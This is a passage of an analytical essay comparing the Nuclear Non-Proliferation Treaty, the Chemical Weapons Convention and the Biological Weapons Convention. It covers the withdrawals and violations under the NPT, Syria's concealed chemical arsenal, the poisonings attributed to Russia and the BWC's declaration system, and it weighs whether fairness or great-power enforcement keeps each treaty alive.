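Scholars disagree about how freely the parties agreed. In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) attribute the outcome to American power. They note that the two superpowers together had failed to obtain a permanent treaty in the 1960s, but the United States, now without a rival, succeeded in 1995 by pressuring other states and dividing its opponents. They argue that if the United States had only wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, it could have won support more easily by recommitting to disarmament.

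South Africa is a harder case for this account. It had recently dismantled its nuclear weapons and had great moral authority among non-aligned states. Pretorius and Sauer describe how a commission led by the American and South African vice presidents helped move South Africa from supporting a limited extension of the treaty to supporting an indefinite one. But in *Birth of a norm champion*, Onderco and Van Wyk think scholars have given American pressure too much credit and overlooked South Africa's domestic debates.

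The non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty lapse. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force, and the parties have never concluded a ban on producing material for bombs.

### Refusals, secret programmes and one withdrawal

Seven states account for the treaty's most serious failures. South Sudan is also outside the NPT, but it only became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons.

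| State | Relation to the NPT | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 |
| Israel | Never joined | Has nuclear weapons but does not acknowledge them |
| Iraq | Party since 1969 | Ran a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Libya | Party since 1975 | Ran a secret programme and gave it up in 2003 |
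| North Korea | Joined in 1985 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested in 2006 |
| Iran | Party since 1970 | Hid nuclear activities from inspectors; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 |

India best supports the view that inequality does harm. Its government argued that the treaty would preserve a world of nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" instead of leading to disarmament. Kumar doubts that such ideas were the main reason for India's decision not to join, and says that scholars have mostly accepted the official explanation without testing it. Pretorius and Sauer emphasise India's ambitions, including its wish for a permanent seat on the Security Council.

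India also faced a threat from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The treaty recognised China as a nuclear power but would have required India to remain without nuclear weapons. Security and inequality therefore overlap as explanations for India's refusal to join. An equal ban that China obeyed would have removed much of India's reason to arm, regardless of any feeling of injustice. But India's pursuit of status suggests that it might have refused an equal ban as well.

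Pakistan mainly feared India, and began seeking a bomb after losing the 1971 war to it. An NPT without special rights for the five would not have eased that fear as long as India remained outside. American policy also made it easier for Pakistan to stay out of the treaty. According to Craig and colleagues, Washington chose to ignore Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

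Israel started its nuclear project before the treaty existed. It was a small country surrounded by hostile neighbours, and its leaders saw the bomb as a guarantee of survival. Resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states explains little here, since one of them, France, helped Israel build its reactor.

The United States later weakened one of the incentives for membership. In 2005 it agreed to supply civil nuclear technology to India, which had refused the treaty's obligations. India thus gained a benefit that other states had joined to get. Pretorius and Sauer call the deal a violation of Article III. Kimball and Rydell argue more narrowly that suppliers disregarded a principle, adopted in 1995, that their customers should accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

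Iraq and Libya accepted the NPT's terms and then broke them in secret. Both had enough reason to want a bomb without any grievance against the five recognised nuclear powers. Iraq fought a long war with Iran in the 1980s, saw Israel as an enemy and wanted to lead the Arab world. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, even though the reactor was under safeguards. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted prestige and a deterrent against stronger enemies, and got much of his equipment through a network based in Pakistan. He gave up his weapons programme in 2003 in a deal that helped end Libya's isolation.

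Cheating by a few members, including Iraq, did indirectly add to the grievance about one-sided inspections that Tannenwald describes. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites while its secret programme went on elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice just before it took effect, and completed the process in 2003. That year it accused the United States of threatening it with nuclear war and the IAEA of bias. It also assured the Security Council that it would not build nuclear weapons, but it later built them.

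Pretorius and Sauer note that North Korea pointed to the nuclear powers' example to justify its weapons, but that most observers regard its exit from the treaty as self-interested. That seems right, since its violations began before it left, and it had lost its Soviet protector while still facing American and South Korean forces. But the state it most feared was one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers, so an equal and effective ban would have reduced that threat.

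### Iran and the attacks on its nuclear sites

Iran has denied wanting a bomb and defends uranium enrichment as a right under Article IV. It concealed nuclear work from the IAEA and stockpiled uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Like Iraq and North Korea, it had powerful enemies, including Israel, which has an undeclared nuclear arsenal, and the United States, which had been hostile since the 1979 revolution.

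On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, as Al-Monitor reports in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

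Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had not revealed what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

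Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026. Lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that in November a senior member of parliament questioned the point of the treaty after the attacks.

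The attacks came long after Iran's violations, so they cannot explain why it cheated, but they explain much better why it might leave the treaty. Iran does complain about inequality, but its main charge is that two nuclear-armed states, one a founder of the NPT and the other never a member, attacked the safeguarded sites of a state without nuclear weapons. This might worry other non-nuclear states even if they accept that five countries may keep their arsenals, because being a party under safeguards did not protect Iran.

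### Would disarmament win more support?

These cases suggest that inequality rarely makes a state build a bomb. But it might make other states less willing to stop a state that tries, as Müller describes. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examines this possibility as part of what he calls the "linkage hypothesis", the claim that progress on disarmament affects support for non-proliferation.

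International Security's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* distinguishes two kinds of link between the nuclear powers' conduct and proliferation. In a direct link, what the nuclear powers do leads another state to seek the bomb. In an indirect link, their failure to disarm leads other states to withhold help with inspections and sanctions, which makes proliferation easier. Some critics deny that either link exists. Others fear that American disarmament would weaken the protection of allies and push them to seek their own nuclear weapons.

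Knopf sorts the arguments on both sides into five groups: security, institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics, and psychology. In each group, he finds that the objections apply to some states but not to all. For example, the objection that states seek nuclear weapons because of regional rivals, not because of the five, does not fit India, whose regional rival is one of the five. Knopf infers that some linkage probably exists and that its strength varies. This inference is reasonable, but disarmament may still have no effect on a state to which an objection does not apply.

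Knopf considers fairness the most convincing reason to expect a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. Non-nuclear states are asked to accept the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment, while they believe the nuclear powers have not kept the original bargain. Like Müller, he thinks resentment may lead some of them to withhold cooperation, even when cooperating would serve them. His research on security guarantees found that allies pay less attention to the size of the American arsenal than to their relationship with Washington, which counts against the fear that disarmament would alarm them. He expects the overall benefit of disarmament to be modest.

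Christopher Ford, who then worked for a US Senate committee, thought disarmament had no benefit for nonproliferation. In a 2013 speech, *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, he pointed out that the United States had cut its nuclear forces by more than three-quarters since the Cold War. In the same period, India and Pakistan became openly nuclear-armed rivals, North Korea built a bomb and Iran moved closer to one. He also argued that four years of pro-disarmament policy under President Obama had not changed developing countries' positions. The Non-Aligned Movement had just unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of the NPT.

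Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the claim with data from 1945 to 2011. He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states tried to get nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council.

Knopf anticipated this kind of evidence. He argues that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the nuclear powers intend to keep them forever, which they judge by steps such as ratifying the test ban treaty. Kroenig's data on arsenal size do not measure that intention. The Security Council is also an odd place to look for widespread resentment, because only fifteen states sit on it at a time and five of them are the nuclear powers.

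Ford's evidence from the Obama years is more of a problem for Knopf, because Obama did signal an intention to disarm. Knopf considers US ratification of the test ban an especially strong signal, and he could answer that the Senate never ratified it. But if only fully kept promises count, the hypothesis is hard to test.

### Three failed review conferences

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. They adopt a final document only by consensus, so one determined government can prevent an agreement. The conferences of 1975 and 1985 reached consensus, but with conditions attached. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* explains that in 1975 delegations added their own interpretations and reservations to the record. The last conference to agree on a full outcome was in 2010.

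In 2015 the United States blocked the review conference's final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That dispute was partly about inequality, but between Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is not bound by the treaty, and its neighbours, rather than between the five recognised nuclear powers and the other members. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement because the draft referred to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, an objection unrelated to disarmament.

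The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed text. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the statement. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so no state had to block it formally.

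The United States then proposed to save the part of the draft on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia's objections had apparently already led to the removal of a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, annoying Japan and South Korea. This looks more like the breakdown one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's collusion model when great powers fall out than like a revolt by the non-nuclear majority.

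Inequality did affect what the conference might have agreed. The five quarrelled over Iran and Ukraine but worked together to weaken their own obligations. By comparing drafts, the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) found that the last version no longer contained several passages, including:

- criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals;
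- references to a policy of never using nuclear weapons first;
- the principle that a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons.

Non-nuclear states won on one point, keeping language in support of the test ban despite American opposition, but many of them had lost interest in the document as a whole. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) reports widespread indifference to the watered-down draft on the final day, even among the treaty's traditional supporters. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* adds that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. One would expect this sort of quiet disengagement if legitimacy were declining, but pessimism about the outcome could also explain it.

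### Article VI after New START

The nuclear powers' record on disarmament had worsened just before the conference. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. This left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972 (Kimball 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*).

Each power blames another. Russia proposed that it and the United States respect the old limits for one more year. The United States wants talks that include China, which has a fast-growing arsenal. China replied that Washington was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Kimball concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its Article VI obligations.

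Article VI of the NPT requires negotiation in good faith, so the absence of negotiations is more serious than the expiry of an arms control treaty, which does not by itself violate the NPT. In June 2026, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits on their arsenals. For decades, Washington and Moscow could answer their critics by pointing to deep cuts. That answer is weaker now that neither has to accept a limit, but it is too early to tell whether the change will make other states less willing to support inspections.

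### Resentment or power

Pretorius and Sauer believe the NPT's legitimacy is already eroding. They use three tests from the political theorist David Beetham: whether power follows the rules, whether shared beliefs justify those rules, and whether members show their consent through their actions. They find problems with all three. In their view, the US–India deal broke the rules, and the nuclear powers are modernising arsenals that others expected them to give up. Many states have also partly withdrawn their consent, without leaving the NPT, by negotiating a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. They argue that non-nuclear states could legitimately leave the NPT to force progress on disarmament.

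So far none has done so. North Korea left for other reasons, and the current debate in Iran is about the attacks. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (Barnum and Lo, 2020) found little sign of a widening split between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It used a statistical method to place governments' review conference statements on a scale from non-proliferation to disarmament. The study came out before the failures of 2022 and 2026, and it measures what governments say they want, which may not reveal how much effort they will put into enforcement.

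Craig and colleagues attribute the treaty's survival to American power. During the Cold War, states such as Pakistan could avoid American pressure because Washington needed them against Moscow. After the Soviet collapse, the United States could press friends and enemies alike. It promoted Security Council statements against proliferation, stronger inspections and searches of suspect ships, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons or soon would. They argue that the regime grew stronger even though many states thought it unjust, and therefore reject the view that two cooperating superpowers enforce the treaty better than a single dominant one.

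The small number of nuclear-armed states is some evidence for the power explanation, but doesn't prove it. Scheinman (2021) recalls forecasts from the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have the bomb, whereas nine have it today. He lists likely reasons that include American security guarantees and cooperation among major powers, but also wide support for the norm against proliferation. Most states never had to be coerced, and the Carnegie Endowment thought it unlikely that many would build a bomb just out of frustration with American hypocrisy.

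Iran also shows a limit of enforcing the treaty by force. Bombing can destroy an enrichment plant, but inspectors need a government's cooperation to keep track of its uranium. The IAEA had verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before June 2025, but seventeen months later it could not say where that uranium was.

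## The Chemical Weapons Convention: an equal ban with inspections

The United States and Russia did the most to shape the CWC, and they owned nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons. Both destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection, though many years late. Syria gassed its own people while a party to the convention, and Western governments have accused Russia of poisoning its opponents and using banned chemicals in Ukraine.

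### How the ban works

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep making and storing it. The CWC also requires them to destroy their stocks. A new party first declares the location and quantity of its weapons, its production plants and a general plan for destroying them. As Crawford notes, it must also destroy any chemical weapons it has abandoned on another state's territory. Inspectors from the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, then compare the declaration with what they find and verify the destruction.

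Syria followed this procedure in 2026 for weapons left over from the Assad government. In June it declared another production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In July the OPCW's Executive Council approved inspection arrangements for both sites and a plan for verifying the destruction. In August inspectors checked the stocks against the declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were empty, but the CWC counts a munition designed to release a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, filled or not.

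Parties must also destroy their production plants or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use. The OPCW still inspects some plants more than ten years after their conversion. In the winter of 2025–26 it visited one in Russia and one in Iraq, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

A state could rebuild an arsenal in civilian factories, so inspectors visit those too. The CWC sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. In 2025 the OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries:

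- 11 at sites handling Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agent VX;
- 49 at sites handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which could serve as weapons or ingredients for them but also have limited commercial uses;
- 10 at sites handling Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas used in the First World War;
- 130 at other chemical plants.

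Unlike NPT safeguards, these rules apply to American and Russian companies as much as to anyone else's. But 200 visits a year cover only a small share of the several thousand plants open to inspection. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that routine inspections need to adapt to changes in the chemical industry. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but its head at the time, Fernando Arias, warned in March that rising costs and insecurity might make that impossible.

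The Technical Secretariat collects evidence, but the parties decide what to do with it. After reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, Arias said his staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request.

### What the founders destroyed

Declared stockpiles totalled 72,304 metric tonnes, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) briefing for student delegates. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria held the rest. The founders therefore had to do most of the disarming, the opposite of the arrangement under the NPT.

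The CWC gave its original parties ten years to destroy their stocks, until April 2007, and allowed extensions of up to five years. Russia and the United States obtained extensions to April 2012 but missed that deadline. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

Both countries had practical reasons for the delay. Many Americans living near the storage depots opposed burning the agents, and the Army had to develop other methods for its sites in Kentucky and Colorado. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and relied partly on foreign help, including about $1 billion from the United States for a plant at Shchuchye in the Urals.

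In 2011, when it was clear that Russia and the United States would both miss the final deadline, the other parties decided by 101 votes to one, with Iran opposed, that late possessors should continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. The parties later gave Syria just 90 days to correct its violations, but Syria was hiding weapons and using them, while Russia and the United States had declared theirs and were destroying them in front of inspectors. That difference makes it harder to see the extra time as a privilege for the powerful. Each of the two founders could also see exactly how far behind the other was, so neither had to fear the hidden cheating that undermines reciprocity.

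Some older weapons remain. Japan abandoned chemical munitions in China during the Second World War and is still paying to dig them up. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. Arias told the Executive Council that the OPCW could not call the destruction period over until all of them had been destroyed.

### Syria's hidden arsenal

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. After threatening air strikes, the United States worked out a disarmament plan with Russia, Assad's main ally. Syria's declared chemicals left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

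But the declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the inspectors have raised 26 issues with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The attacks also continued. Government forces used sarin on civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack hit Douma the next year. The United States responded to both with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

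By then the United States and Russia no longer agreed about Syria. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had been naming the perpetrators of attacks. Russia had no veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to give the organization its own Investigation and Identification Team.

In its first report, in April 2020, the team examined three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once, according to Abdulghany in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The Executive Council inferred that Syria had not declared or destroyed its whole arsenal, and in July 2020 it gave Syria 90 days to declare the remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind the attacks and resolve the open issues.

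Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office. They had never imposed this penalty on a member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria remained bound by all its obligations and could still attend meetings.

The ban worked better in 2013 than later, although its terms stayed the same. In 2013 the great powers cooperated and one of them was threatening force, and Syria gave up its declared stocks within about a year. After that cooperation ended, the OPCW could still identify Syria as responsible for chemical attacks and penalise it, but could not make it hand over the rest of its stocks. This supports the view of Wunderlich and colleagues that unity matters more than a treaty's structure. But the structure did make some difference, because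 majority voting let the other parties investigate a government that a founder was protecting.

### After Assad

Inspectors only began to learn the real size of Syria's chemical weapons programme after Assad fell in December 2024. His government had declared 26 locations, but inspectors have information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. The new authorities have handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents and let inspectors interview people who worked on the programme.

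In January 2026 the OPCW's investigators also attributed an older attack to Assad's forces. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a government helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, reported that her staff had found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency.

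Accounting for everything is difficult even when a government cooperates. Former Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to keep them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials opened an investigation and said that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

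War has also hindered the OPCW's work in Syria. Israel bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles after Assad's fall, and the OPCW team had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but in November 2025 the parties changed the procedure so that the council could consider partial progress. Abdulghany describes this as an exceptional route for Syria alone, and stresses that it does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

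The decision gave the new government a reason to keep cooperating, and the United States and Russia both supported it. Still, Syria got its rights back mainly because its government had changed, since inspectors had not yet established what remained of the arsenal. For more than a decade, they could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find the missing weapons, so a determined government can apparently hide chemical munitions for years from an organisation that suspects it.

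### The poisonings attributed to Russia

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. That summer a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in nearby Amesbury after coming into contact with the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

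Britain asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's experts confirmed the identity of the poison and found it was very pure, but did not say who had made it. In 2020 OPCW tests also found a Novichok-type agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who had fallen ill on a flight in Siberia. Russia again denied responsibility.

If Britain is right about Salisbury, a founder violated the CWC less than six months after it finished destroying its declared stockpile. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and a state that destroys thousands of tonnes of declared weapons can still keep or make a few grams in secret.

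In 2019 the parties, including Russia, agreed by consensus to tighten the rules by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change they had ever made to the schedules. But the OPCW did not suspend any of Russia's rights, and no party requested a challenge inspection there.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that someone had poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill a person counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a laboratory or an animal. He left the response to the parties and the Executive Council.

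### Tear gas in Ukraine

Most of the laboratory evidence from Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas that police may use against crowds but that the CWC bans as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have made three visits at Ukraine's request, and their reports confirm CS in several battlefield samples. In October 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* said that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 violations since 2022 and that Dutch and German intelligence services had concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons.

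In July 2026 Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, in turn accused Ukrainian forces of twice using munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, earlier that year, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Russia has also asked for an OPCW technical visit, and in March the two sides were still discussing its terms.

The OPCW has not said who used the CS in Ukraine. Arias said this was because the 2018 decision authorised his staff to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and the parties would have to authorise the same for any other country. Britain disagrees and wants the staff to identify the users in Ukraine under existing mandates. Russia has no veto over a new mandate, and it is unclear why the parties have not created one. Some governments may not want to take sides in the war, or may consider tear gas less serious than sarin.

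For now, Ukraine investigates and the OPCW gives technical help. In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published the results of a Ukrainian investigation that blamed Russian troops for an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, according to Укрінформ's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*.

Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards. The accusation itself is still Ukraine's, not the OPCW's. Tarabrin said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Later that month, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop using tear gas in the war (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

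Russia has also lost influence in the OPCW. In November 2025 it lost its third election in a row for a seat on the Executive Council, while Ukraine won a seat with 99 votes, according to Particle News' *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia win OPCW council seats as Russia loses bid again*. But there is no sign that these defeats have changed Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

No party has ever withdrawn from the CWC. Syria stayed when it lost its vote, and Russia has stayed despite its election defeats. Parties may stay mainly because leaving would hurt them, rather than out of loyalty to the treaty. A government that left would seem to be admitting that it wanted chemical weapons, and parties could no longer sell it Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. A state that intends to cheat can more easily stay and deny everything.

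### Did the founders give up anything they valued?

The record on destruction is impressive only if the founders would otherwise have kept their weapons. Gas had probably become a poor weapon for them. Weather makes its effects unpredictable, and soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive it. The attacker's own troops may have to wear the same hot, clumsy equipment. Both superpowers also had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack. In 1985, eight years before the CWC opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stockpile. The CWC therefore looks like what Downs and colleagues would call a shallow commitment.

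However, the same law allowed replacements. The United States began producing binary shells in 1987, after an 18-year pause in making chemical weapons. The shells held two less dangerous chemicals that mixed in flight to form nerve agent. The decision to pay for them suggests that the government still saw a use for chemical weapons.

In the final years of negotiation, the United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would divide the parties into haves and have-nots, as the NPT had done. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991 and promised that, once the treaty was in force, the United States would give up even the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

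This is some of the best evidence that equal terms helped the ban win acceptance, because a founder gave up a privilege that others were resisting. But a few months earlier, the United States and its allies had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any themselves. The concession may have been easier because the war had just shown how little they needed gas.

In the BWC of 1972 the parties promised to keep working towards a chemical ban, but the UN General Assembly did not approve the text of the CWC until November 1992. Much of the delay came from disagreement over inspection, which the Soviet Union resisted until the second half of the 1980s. One would expect this from Coe and Vaynman's work on transparency. The long negotiations are therefore better evidence that the founders valued their military secrets than that they valued gas.

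Destruction was also expensive. The United States spent about $40 billion on it over 33 years, starting before the CWC existed. That figure is a poor measure of the weapons' military value, because most of the money went on destroying dangerous old munitions safely, and the Army would have had to deal with many of them anyway. The treaty probably changed Russia's behaviour more than America's. In the 1990s Russia's cheapest option was to leave its weapons in storage, and it might well have done so without a binding obligation and foreign money.

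More recent use shows that gas still has some military value. It can reach people in cellars, caves and trenches, where bullets and shells often cannot, and it is most effective against those without masks. Assad's forces had reason to find it useful against rebels and civilians. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench into the open, where other weapons can hit them. The claim that gas has little military value therefore applies mainly to war between well-equipped armies.

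Russia's conduct fits this narrower claim. Western governments accuse it of using nerve agents for assassination and irritants in trench warfare, but there is no public evidence that it has rebuilt a battlefield arsenal of nerve agents. If the accusations are right, Russia has broken the ban where chemicals were still useful to it, while keeping the part that required it to give up little.

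## The Biological Weapons Convention: an equal ban without inspections

The BWC binds its founders as strictly as the CWC does but has no inspectors, so its record is close to a test of whether equal terms are enough on their own. The early record is poor. The Soviet Union helped write the ban, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had given up its own weapons before the treaty existed and did not start making them again when it learned what the Soviet Union had done.

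### The American renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army finished destroying its stocks by 1973.

A government review that year had found little military need for the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon also faced political pressure. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had caused protests, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve agent.

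But trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that germs released into the air could reach people over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate. That potential was also a reason to give the weapons up. Biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, and poorer countries might learn from an American programme that they were worth having. A ban on everyone would preserve the advantage of states that could afford better weapons, so a strong power can favour an equal treaty out of self-interest.

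Nixon presented the decision as an example to others and hoped it would "contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding" (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2026). He asked for nothing in return. The United States disarmed before there were any terms, so its renunciation is weak evidence that equal terms persuade founders to disarm.

### What the treaty has in place of inspectors

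In 1968 Britain proposed that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. It thought that no one could verify a biological ban with the methods of the time, but that a ban was still worth having. Its 1969 draft would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used the weapons. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon until 1971, when it and the United States submitted identical drafts of a biological treaty. These left out the Secretary-General's investigations. The United States had already decided to disarm, so it had less reason to insist on checks.

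The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as its depositaries. As in the CWC, the ban depends on purpose, so a party may keep germs and toxins for peaceful uses, including defensive research.

Governments have rarely used the treaty's two formal procedures, consultation under Article V and a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. In 1997 Cuba called a consultative meeting to accuse the United States of releasing a crop pest over the island, but the meeting did not resolve the accusation. Russia called another in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and then made the first complaint under Article VI. When Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

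Most governments evidently did not believe Russia's charge, but the Council voted without findings from inspectors. A separate UN procedure allows the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, but not secret production.

In 1986 the parties added annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), these cover research centres, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The Implementation Support Unit collects the declarations and is the treaty's only permanent staff. In 2022 the parties agreed to enlarge it from three people to four.

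Many parties submit no confidence-building declarations. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, report that the share taking part did not pass half in any year until 2021. It has risen since. In CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, counted 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the latter from about 60 percent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 had arrived for that year.

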